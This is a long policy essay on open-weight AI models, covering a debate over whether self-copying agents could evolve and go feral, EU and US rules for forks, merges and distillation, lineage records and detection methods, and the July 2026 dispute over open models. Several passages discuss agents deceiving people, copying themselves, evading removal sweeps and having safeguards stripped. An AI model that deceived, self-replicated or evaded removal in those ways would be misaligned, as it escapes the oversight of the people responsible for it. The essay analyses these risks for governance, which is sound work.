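Müller and colleagues begin their reply to Boudry's letter with the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues go further and say that when the collapse of society is possible, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

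A principle about what to do under uncertainty can't make an event more probable, so it doesn't answer Boudry's claim that the danger is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. They do give some evidence that the danger is probable, which is that Hendrycks reached the same alarming "intuition" as they did. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two views were independent, but Müller and colleagues rely on Hendrycks's paper in their argument.

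Precaution can make the dispute about likelihood less important for some decisions. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause damage L, and that a rule costing C would remove a fraction r of the risk. The rule is worth its cost if

p·r·L > C

Suppose L is $10 trillion and r is 0.1. A rule that costs $1 billion is worth having if p is above 0.1%, which many sceptics might accept. A rule that costs $200 billion needs p to be above 20%, so the decision on that rule depends on who is right about the likelihood. The Rio wording is consistent with this because it refers to "cost-effective" measures.

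Treating the damage as infinite doesn't settle the matter either, because any measure with the slightest chance of helping would then be justified, whatever its drawbacks. That would include measures that contradict each other, such as banning open models and spreading them so that defenders can use them.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the precautionary principle tends to ignore what people lose by going without a technology. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, and the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots that COVID caused far more often. He accepts that a narrower rule might apply to catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore agree on at least one measure but disagree about how urgent the danger is.

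The reply is stronger on rare failures. Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding under full human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour. Suppose a developer tests a refund agent on 10,000 conversations and finds no serious failures. The usual upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of tests, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures a day across a million daily conversations. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, so it doesn't cover failures that depend on something the tests never include.

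Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for millennia, knowing nothing about genes. In their paper, he and Friederich mention one of the risks, that a potato variety could turn poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A farmer could stop planting that variety, but nobody can recall released weights. Still, rare failures are a stronger argument for better testing than for the fifth step, because a model could fail disastrously once in a million conversations even if no selfish trait had ever helped its ancestors to spread.

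### Deception and self-copying

Müller and colleagues see deception as a link between these failures and evolution. They argue that an agent gains leverage over people by deceiving them, and might use that leverage to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Their argument applies whether the deception evolved or came from training.

Boudry thinks that what looks like deception in a language model is mostly imitation of human writing. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver or its genes because it helps them leave more copies. He writes that a deployed model has no such stake in being believed.

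If a marketplace listing exaggerates what an agent can do, and shops install and fork the agent more often as a result, the exaggeration increases the number of copies. Boudry points out that laboratories retrain their models when they notice deception, which puts deceptive models at a disadvantage. This is true of models behind an API, but when the weights are open, the old version stays in circulation and competes with the retrained one.

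Boudry and Friederich raise the separate problem that, although a selfish agent might hide its selfishness from its breeders, this can't explain where the selfishness came from. The argument therefore risks being circular. Ofria's programs show one way to avoid this. They had no hidden aim, and fast copying evolved together with the behaviour that passed the test because only programs with both left many descendants. However, those programs already copied themselves between tests, so the example shows how a filter can fail once people no longer control reproduction, but not how they lose that control.

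Müller and colleagues think self-copying could provide that step. In the tests they cite, some systems copied themselves, mostly when instructed to, which is well short of a self-sustaining population.

### If some agents went feral

Boudry expects some AI systems to eventually reproduce without supervision, either by accident or because somebody wants them to. Like Müller and colleagues, he thinks these systems would be difficult to remove, because an imperfect method of removal favours the ones that evade it.

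Suppose there are a million ordinary copies and 1,000 evasive ones, and each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones. After two sweeps, 100 ordinary and 250 evasive copies remain. The sweeps have reduced the population by more than 99.9%, but most of the survivors are evasive. If the survivors can reproduce, the next population will start from them.

Boudry doesn't think this would end in catastrophe. He compares it to the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without either side winning. But he and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they have no source of variation of their own and people write the improvements. The history of malware is therefore only weak evidence about programs that could improve by themselves.

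Boudry also observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A feral agent that lived on customers' payments would similarly depend on people, and would lose its income if it ruined them. One that ran on stolen computers would depend on people less directly. Boudry notes an exception to the biological pattern, since humans drove several species of large mammal to extinction. But he thinks feral AI systems would face competition from well-behaved ones.

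The two sides also disagree about how much evolution would have to happen before feral agents became dangerous. Müller and colleagues warned of a "Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the virus behind COVID came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI systems have always been domesticated. That comparison leaves out training, which would already have given an escaped agent the ability to write code and imitate people. Selection would only have to adjust how it used those abilities. But the agent would also start with whatever restraint its makers had trained into it.

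### What openness adds

Much of this copying, variation and selection could also happen in a closed laboratory that breeds its own models. The laboratory can put every generation through the same tests, record each model's parents and delete a line that turns out badly. It can also breed models quickly, because nobody has to download anything between rounds. But one team chooses the tests, so any problem the tests can't detect will go undetected in every descendant.

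When thousands of developers modify models independently, they produce more variation and are under weaker common control. Suppose 5,000 independent developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of releasing an agent with no limit on copying itself. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. For a single, equally careless laboratory, it is 0.1%. Müller and colleagues' concern about open weights is strongest here, because the outcome depends on the least careful developer.

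But diversity reduces the risk that a single flaw affects every user at once. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of a flaw that makes it pay any claim containing a certain phrase. If 1,000 shops all use one model, there is a 5% chance that all of them are vulnerable. If they are spread evenly over 20 independently made models, the expected number of vulnerable shops is still 50, but the chance that all 1,000 are vulnerable is practically zero, and the chance that at least some are vulnerable rises to 64%. Openness can therefore replace a rare, large failure with more frequent, smaller ones.

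Whether that is an improvement depends on how large a small failure can become. Fifty shops overpaying refunds is a limited problem, but a single agent that can support and copy itself might grow into a larger one. The benefit also shrinks when the models aren't really independent, and many derivatives on Hugging Face descend from a few families such as Qwen.

Open weights also let outsiders look for flaws and build defences, as Hugging Face's staff did when closed models refused to analyse the code from an attack. Relying on this scrutiny for every variant would be unwise, since most uploads probably attract few careful readers.

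Judging a particular release means estimating its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what would exist anyway, minus any risk it removes by helping defenders. If ten similar open models are already available, another refund model adds very little. Nor does a release add much if an attacker could do the same harm with a closed model or ordinary malware. By contrast, the first open-weight model able to earn its own running costs and set up its own copies could add a great deal of risk, even if a closed model had been able to do both for a year, because the closed model's provider could have shut off every copy.

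Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can be misleading. Suppose each of 20 releases raises the yearly chance of a self-sustaining population of AI systems by 0.2 percentage points. Every developer could truthfully say that their model added almost nothing to the risk from models already public, but together the releases would raise the yearly chance by four percentage points.

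## Rules for forks, adapters and merges

If twenty developers each add a little to a shared risk, a regulator has to decide how much responsibility each one bears. With modified models, even the number of models may be unclear. Suppose a company publishes a base model and a developer trains an adapter for it to handle refunds. A third party merges the result with a Portuguese-language model, and a fourth compresses the merged model to four bits per weight. If the compressed model starts paying refunds on forged receipts, each of the four can plausibly blame another.

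### Four tests for a new model

A law could treat a changed model as new because of the computing spent on the change, because it behaves differently, because somebody has given it a new purpose, or simply because somebody has redistributed it. The four tests disagree about common derivatives:

| Test | Refund adapter | Half-and-half merge | Four-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Not new: a tiny share of the base's | Not new: almost no training of its own | Not new: no training |
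| Change in behaviour | New if the replies differ enough | Unknown until someone tests it | Usually not new |
| Change of purpose | New: general text to refunds | Depends on what its maker offers it for | Not new |
| Redistribution | New once published | New once published | New once published |

Redistribution is the easiest test to apply, because a hub knows which account uploaded a file. But it would make somebody answerable for every compressed copy, even one that behaves just like the original. A behaviour test is closest to what people worry about, but someone has to choose the questions and decide how large a difference counts.

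Under a purpose test, an unchanged file can count as a new product, since the same weights could answer customers in one company and reject job applicants in another. A developer can calculate compute before publishing, but compute has little to do with harm, since people have stripped the safeguards from open models within minutes.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act recognises that people fine-tune models into new ones but doesn't specify when someone who does this becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines published that July.

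The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models). Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

For some large language models that use all their weights for every token, the guidelines allow developers to approximate training compute as

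C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Suppose the refund developer fine-tunes a model of this kind, with 7 billion weights, on 100 million tokens. That takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it took 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²³. She is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000.

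P is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and the rule depends only on the amount of text. She would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. Repeated fine-tuning wouldn't reach that threshold either. Each round like hers adds 1/150,000 of the original compute, so even 40 generations, about the longest line of descent on Hugging Face, would add less than 0.03%.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. In the example, the fixed threshold is about a sixth of the one based on the original model's compute, but the refund developer's compute is still nearly 8,000 times smaller than the fixed threshold.

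A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

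The threshold applies only to modifications by anyone other than the original provider. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says that when a provider develops its own model further, the result always counts as the same model. Alibaba therefore can't end its duties for a Qwen model by fine-tuning it again.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes changes including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. It lists no change to the rules for people who modify models.

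### Changes the compute test misses

Averaging two models with 7 billion weights each takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 21 billion operations. That is one ten-trillionth of the threshold in the example, so a merge looks like no change if only the averaging operations count.

Under an annex to the guidelines, developers estimating a merged model's cumulative compute must include the compute that went into the weights they combined. The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced. Merging two unrelated models that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would produce a model at 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold even though neither parent was. The guidelines don't specify whether the parents' compute also counts as compute "used for the modification" under the one-third rule. This hardly matters for the usual merge, between two light fine-tunes of one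 base, because nearly all the compute is in the base they share.

The rules treat distillation differently. A developer who trains a student model on a teacher's answers must count the compute used to generate those answers, unless they are public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A student may therefore inherit much of its teacher's behaviour without the teacher's training counting towards the student's 10²⁵ threshold.

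Removing safeguards is the hardest case. Someone who strips the refusals from one of the most advanced open models may well have changed its systemic risk significantly, which would make them a provider under the Commission's general standard, but they would use far less compute than the threshold in the Commission's compute indicator. The Commission defends this threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will alter systemic risk. This implies that the provider of an advanced open model can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should account for them in its own risk assessment.

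If so, the original company is responsible for the stripped copies, at least to the extent that it must plan for them. No one has a comparable duty for a stripped 7-billion-parameter model, because providers of ordinary models must document their models and take copyright measures but don't have to assess systemic risk.

EU law does apply a purpose test to AI systems, meaning finished products, but not to the models inside them. Someone who takes the refund model and sells it for ranking job applicants could become responsible for a high-risk system without changing any weights. Mayer Brown reports that draft guidance from May 2026 treats sellers as intending high-risk uses if they describe a system as broadly applicable and don't exclude those uses. The duties for high-risk uses begin in December 2027.

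Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall would end official distribution, but every downloaded copy would still work.

### Exemptions for open models

Even a modifier who crosses the one-third threshold may have few obligations if they release the resulting model openly. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

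The exemption also depends on the provider not making money from access to the model. A provider would lose it even if it charged only commercial users, or if it hosted the model exclusively on a website that shows advertisements. It can still offer optional paid support.

The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already been transparent. This is less convincing for derivatives, because nobody can tell from a file of weights who changed it or what examples they used. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that only 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card.

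### Licences as a tool of control

A licence lets a developer set conditions on derivatives without waiting for a regulator. Anyone who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy the work, and the developer can then ask a hub to remove the derivative, or sue.

Enforcing a licence depends on the owner noticing the breach and caring enough to act. The owner also needs rights to enforce, and many countries have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. Many uploaders replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one, and the new label usually stays.

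The EU exemption gives developers a reason to keep licence restrictions light. Under the guidelines, a licence that allows only research doesn't qualify as open source. Neither does one that requires companies with very many users to get a separate agreement, as Meta's Llama licences do above 700 million monthly users.

The guidelines are less clear about safety conditions. One passage allows no restrictions on use except requirements to credit the author and share derivatives on comparable terms. A later one accepts terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't single people out unfairly. The refund developer could probably forbid the use of her model for fraud, but it is harder to say whether she could forbid payments without human approval. Her license would also have to require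 makers of derivatives to pass such a term on, or it might apply only to the first generation.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves. To qualify, the refund developer would need about 24 million times as much computing as she used. Somebody who strips the safeguards from a frontier model on rented hardware would fall almost as far short, so the law wouldn't treat them as a frontier developer either.

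New York's legislature took a different approach to distilled models when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so this clause was aimed at large companies too. The governor signed the bill in December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

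### Adapters and merges as genetic material

A regulator could instead ask for records from everyone in the chain, even those who don't count as the maker of a new model. Rana and Singh report that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry proposed treating adapters, fine-tunes and merges as genetic material. On this view, an adapter matters less as a product than as something later models can inherit, so a regulator would want to know where it came from and where it went.

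Rana and Singh turn this into a duty for developers of "high-impact agentic systems". These developers would keep lineage records of adapters and merges, and also of system prompts, memories, tool libraries, deployment settings and the reward models that score answers during training. The longer list makes sense for agents, whose behaviour depends on much more than their weights. For the refund agent, a record could look something like this:

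| Part | Entry in the record | A question it could answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version and fingerprint of the file | Does a newly found flaw in this base affect the agent? |
| Adapter | Maker, date, description of the refund conversations | Did the examples come from staff who paid doubtful claims? |
| Merge | Each parent and its share | Did one parent lack safeguards? |
| Quantization | Method and number of bits | Did anyone test the model after compressing it? |
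| Skills | Source and version of each | Which agents contain the bad courier skill? |
| Settings | Approval limit raised from $0 to $50, by whom | Where in the lineage did the approval step disappear? |

The last entry would be particularly useful. If thousands of refund agents pay without asking, an investigator could use the records to find out whether the change came from one popular fork or hundreds of developers made it separately. If it came from one fork, a single repair might solve most of the problem once other forks copy it.

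Records of descent also help defenders decide what to test. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, cite research that found that prompts designed to get around a base model's safeguards worked better on its fine-tunes than prompts designed against unrelated models. A developer who learns of an attack on the base model would therefore want a list of its descendants.

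### Signed files

A record is useful only if it describes the file somebody actually has. Developers can make that link with a digital signature:

1. A program reads each file and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash.
2. The program lists all the files with their hashes in a small document called a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only she holds.
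4. She publishes the files, the manifest and the signature together.
5. A shop that downloads them recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with her public key, which anyone may have.

If everything matches, the shop has exactly the files she signed. The signature doesn't show that the model is safe or that her account of its ancestry is true. Anyone who stole her key could also sign in her name.

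How far a signed record can prove descent depends on the kind of derivative. An adapter leaves the base file unchanged, so anyone can compare that file's hash with the one the original company signed. A simple quantization or merge is a fixed calculation. If the record gives the exact recipe and software version, a checker with the parent files can repeat the calculation and should get the same file. An ordinary fine-tune is harder to check because its hash has no relation to its parent's, and repeating the training is expensive and often gives slightly different weights. Signing a declaration of a fine-tune's parentage therefore doesn't prove that the declaration is true.

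Rana and Singh also want agent variants to be revocable. A signer could publish a list of withdrawn signatures, and marketplaces and scaffolds could check it before loading anything. This would stop a bad version from spreading among people whose software checks the list, but anyone else could still run it.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what the files in a signed manifest contain. Common formats for software bills of materials, such as CycloneDX and SPDX, now also have fields for AI models.

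To make one for the refund agent, a program would record the name, version, supplier, licence and hash of every part in the package, then do the same for the parts inside those parts, such as the code libraries in the courier skill. The developer would add what the program couldn't detect, such as the origin of the refund conversations, and sign the result.

If somebody later discovered that version 1.3 of the courier skill sends customers' addresses to a stranger, the marketplace could search its bills of materials and warn every affected shop the same day. Without bills of materials, it would have to open each package to check for that version.

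A search by exact hash fails if the skill has changed even slightly, because one extra space gives the file a new hash. Near-copies under other names are common in skill catalogues, so a marketplace would have to combine exact hashes with similarity measures like those Zhu and colleagues used, and accept some false matches.

### Recovering undeclared lineage from weights

Some developers won't declare a parent, or will declare the wrong one. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to establish descent from the weights themselves. They take a suspected parent P and a suspected child C and construct a third model from the difference between them:

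θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the two models, and θ₀ are the weights from which the parent's training began. The third model is supposed to capture the parts of the parent's knowledge that the child lost or altered. For language models, the researchers put 300 questions to all three models and collect five answers to each question from each model. If C came from P, the answers from C and the third model should together account for P's answers. A small network, trained on pairs of models whose relationship is known, scores how well they do so.

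The method recognised 97% of the true pairs among Hugging Face models derived from Llama 3.1 8B, and wrongly linked 2% of the unrelated pairs. For a Qwen2.5 family, the figures were 99% and 1%. These are good results, but the two collections held only 27 and 51 derivatives. Even a 2% false-match rate would be a nuisance on a large hub, because comparing one undeclared model with 1,000 possible parents would produce about 20 false matches along with the true one.

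Distillation hides descent much better than fine-tuning, because the student doesn't inherit any weights. Shang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. To compare a student with the suspected original, they first distilled the student into a model with the original's design. They detected 76% of the students that classified 65% of images correctly, and 36% of those that classified 49% correctly. The researchers argue that someone evading detection would want an accurate student and so would probably be caught. But the original classified 90% correctly, so even their best student was a poor copy, and the experiment can't show what would happen with language models.

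Deleting a large share of a model's weights also made its ancestry harder to detect, but deleting around half damaged the model so much that few people would want it.

### Recovering lineage from probabilities

A customer who rents a model can't inspect its weights, so Ogawa and colleagues use only the probabilities that a model assigns to given text. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities a model assigns to its training examples, and a child fine-tuned from that model inherits some of the increase.

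Their method compares every possible parent with every possible child on a list of known training tasks. A child should do better than its true parent on exactly one task, the one it was trained on last. Compared with its grandparent it should do better on two, and compared with a cousin it should do better on some tasks and worse on others. The score for f being the parent of m is

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

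where δ₁ and δ₂ are the child's largest and second-largest improvements on any task, and δ_min is its lowest value, which is negative if the child got worse at something.

In an invented example, model A is a base, B is A trained on refunds, and C is B trained on Portuguese. From B to C, the refund score stays the same and the Portuguese score rises by 0.5, so s is 0.5. From A to C, the refund score rises by 0.4 and the Portuguese score by 0.5, so s is only 0.1. From C to B, which is the wrong direction, s is −0.5. A program selects the family tree with the highest total s.

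Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small trees, each of seven or nine models, and tried to reconstruct them. This method found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples, and 56% of the time with similar examples that the models hadn't trained on. Guessing at random would give about 17% in the seven-model trees. An auditor checking a stranger's model will rarely have the training examples, so 56% is the more realistic figure.

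Even that figure may overstate how well the method works. A simpler comparison of the models' outputs, which did not use the training examples, scored 51%, and results varied widely between trees. For the trees based on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the new method did worse than naming the base as every model's parent. The test also relied on conditions that a real hub does not offer. The researchers knew which model was the base, had a complete list of training tasks and every model in the tree, and left out merges.

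The same trees were easy to reconstruct when the weights were available. Simply comparing the distances between the models' weights revealed every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent. This kind of tracing is therefore most promising for undeclared fine-tunes of open-weight models and probably least promising for distilled models behind an API.

### Hobbyists and false declarations

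Lineage records could burden people who modify models for fun. A student who spends a weekend on an adapter won't write an audit report, and if a hub required one, she might upload the adapter somewhere that didn't. EU law already avoids burdening many such people, because it treats supplying a model as placing it on the market only when this is done as part of a commercial activity.

Software that trains an adapter can fill in most of the record of how it was made. It has to load the base model first, so it can log the base's hash, the date and the settings automatically. The person training the adapter only has to describe the data. Automatic records could reach far more derivatives than a law aimed at "providers", though a careless default would repeat the same mistake in thousands of records.

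False declarations are harder to deal with. An uploader who has dropped the Gemma licence has a reason to hide the parent model, and an unknown developer might falsely claim descent from a famous model to attract downloads. A signature at least links the false declaration to a key, but the uploader can easily generate a new one.

A hub could check declarations with a weight-based test. Suppose 10,000 fine-tunes declare a parent and 500 of the declarations are false. With the error rates that Shang and colleagues report for Llama, the test would reject about 490 of the false declarations and 285 true ones, so more than a third of the rejected uploaders would be honest. The test is therefore accurate enough to justify questioning an uploader, but not to justify automatic penalties. The share of honest uploaders among those rejected could be even larger, because false claims within one family,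 such as naming a grandparent as the parent, are harder to detect than claims that name an unrelated model.

### Starting with the most used variants

The other practical problem is the number of models. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models in August 2026. If each model's record took an hour to check, and a full-time inspector worked 1,800 hours a year, checking them all would take about 1,600 inspectors a full year.

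About 44,000 repositories account for nearly all downloads, so regulators could argue that they need not check the rest. Inspecting those 44,000 would take 24 people one year. Every model could have an automatic record from the start, and further requirements, such as tests and a named contact, could apply once its use passed some level. A student who made an adapter over a weekend would not face these further requirements unless thousands of people started using it.

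Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because automated tests inflate some counts and private copies aren't counted. A developer could also stay below the limit by uploading the same model under twenty names. A hub could detect this from the hashes only if the files were identical.

A model can be influential without being popular itself. A merge with 150 downloads might be the parent of an adapter with a million. A regulator could also count the downloads of a model's descendants, but that would require the lineage records that the duty was meant to produce. This is a reason to ask everybody for the easy, automatic record and reserve the burdensome duties for the variants that turn out to matter.

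Duties that depend on a variant's popularity take effect only after it has spread. This may be acceptable for refund agents, because a marketplace can warn shops and publish a corrected version. It would be too late for an agent that could pay its own costs and set up its own copies, since one download might be enough for it to spread.

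## Rules for release, hosting and deployment

Duties that begin only when a model becomes popular come too late for some agents. Before publication, one organisation holds every copy of the weights and can test them, change them or keep them private. After publication, control depends on other organisations, each of which sees only part of what happens.

### Who can act, and what they can see

Suppose a company publishes a base model on a hub, the refund developer builds her agent on it, and a shop installs the agent from a marketplace and runs it on a rented server. Someone could intervene at five points:

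| Who | What they can do | What they can see | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model, filter its training data, delay or withhold release | Training data and test results | What people do with downloaded copies |
| Model hub | Refuse or remove files, close accounts | Uploaded files, declared parents, download requests | Copies on private disks, and what a model does once it runs |
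| Cloud provider | Refuse a customer, stop a server | Who pays, and for how much computing | Usually, which model is running and what it writes |
| Agent marketplace | Scan, rank and remove listings | Package contents, versions, installs | Changes a shop makes after installing |
| Deploying organisation | Limit permissions, require approval, switch the agent off | The agent's payments and messages | Where its parts came from, and whether other shops have the same problem |

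A company that hosts a model for customers can see their prompts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best positioned to deal with misuse. That may be true when a business uses a hosted model, but a business that runs its own copy has no host to notice misuse.

### Before the weights are public

In a staged release, a developer first gives access to a few people, or releases a weaker version, and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a version with 124 million weights in February and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. A developer can also offer a model through an API before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese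 AI Models*. For those eleven days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model from everyone. The model appeared on several leaderboards in that time, but eleven days is a short time to look for rare failures.

Delaying the next stage of a release helps only if some finding would stop it. A capability threshold defines that finding in advance. *Beyond the Binary* favours such an approach, tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety. For self-replication, a developer could decide to withhold the weights if the model completes every step, from obtaining a server to starting a working copy, in more than 5% of trials. If none of 60 trials succeeds, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

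The testers should first remove the model's refusals, since somebody will do so after release. They also have to allow for better scaffolds being built later, which can make an agent much more capable without any change to the weights, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. The developer of an open model can't add restrictions when that happens, so its threshold needs a wider margin.

Developers can filter training data to limit the harmful information people can get from a model, even after someone removes its refusals. For example, if a developer removes documents about making a virus more infectious, the model will contain little information on that subject. But a person who has those documents can fine-tune the model on them or paste them into a prompt.

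Filters also make many mistakes. If 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token collection is dangerous, that is 150 million tokens. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves 1.5 million. If it also wrongly removes 1% of everything else, the developer loses 150 billion harmless tokens, about a thousand for every dangerous token removed.

Filtering training data is a poor way to prevent self-replication. A model that copies itself has to rent a server, copy files and start a program. These are routine tasks for system administrators, and a model that had never read about them would be a bad coding assistant.

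### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 was released during an American argument over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 17 July Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, argued on X for restricting them. LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* (2026) reports his argument that open weights would slow the economy, by which he meant discourage investment in frontier models, and lead to a kind of "AI communism". He also argued that nobody could govern such models after publication. He suggested that agencies issue guidance creating enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies back away from the models, rather than ban them explicitly.

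Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to copy US models through large-scale distillation, according to Uren (2026) in the Lawfare newsletter *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was possible that Moonshot would face sanctions or be added to the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending it US technology. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to get chips, but wouldn't by itself stop an American from downloading Kimi K3.

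It is unclear how much distillation contributed. Ball himself doubted that it could explain Kimi K3's performance, and Nathan Lambert thinks people overstate its effect in general. The accusation has little to do with safety, because a model trained on a rival's outputs is no more dangerous than another model with the same abilities and safeguards. The rival may still have a good claim for damages.

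On 24 July, companies and organisations published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The first 25 signatories included Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia. LeMagIT counted 77 signatories within days, including Google and OpenAI, and the dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control* later reported more than 230.

The letter's signatories argued that open models let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced systems without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one provider. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reports that they also asked the government to widen access to computing and pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They defended distillation as a common technique and wanted the law to deal with unlawful copying separately. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations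 urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they conceded "real and distinct risks": developers lose control of released weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They responded that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones. According to Uren, a source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. OpenAI still signed the letter, but Anthropic did not. After critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it. According to dri.es, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory tests for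 sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

The signatories had a recent example of defensive use. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 for the company's own investigation because the providers of closed models couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Uren adds that they used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company said that the analysis took hours instead of days and that no sensitive data left its computers.

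This is good evidence that defenders needed an open model that week, but weaker evidence that they will always need one, because OpenAI and Anthropic already give selected security firms access to less restricted models and could extend it to more firms. Even with that access, though, an investigator's data would leave her own machines.

The case against releasing the most capable models is that nobody can make them safe in the hands of a determined owner, who can train away the refusals and leave out any filter meant to run alongside the model. Uren opposes a ban but expects that open models will soon be capable of a similar attack and that someone will strip their safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel are more hopeful. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they argue that technical safeguards, preparation by society and new standards could make open models safer, which is a more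 modest goal than making them safe. If a model can run a serious cyberattack unaided, better release standards may matter less than how quickly hospitals and power companies patch their software.

Tech Policy Press published a middle position, that a ban would be a terrible idea but open models should have the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones. This seems right for most models. But if a model fails a test and no available safeguard could help it pass, equal treatment means not publishing it. Just Security published a further objection to a ban, that ending open-weight development in America would send users to Chinese models without slowing China.

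### Export controls

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends something to foreigners. The US order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 in June was an unpublished letter. According to National Law Review, a second letter exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

Khawam (2026) starts from that order in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Anthropic was such a chokepoint because it controlled every running copy of Fable. A similar order to Moonshot in August could have shut down Moonshot's own service, but other companies would have kept running Kimi K3.

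A US rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but the government announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed it and controlled rented computing instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department's export-control bureau, BIS, says the aim is to prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

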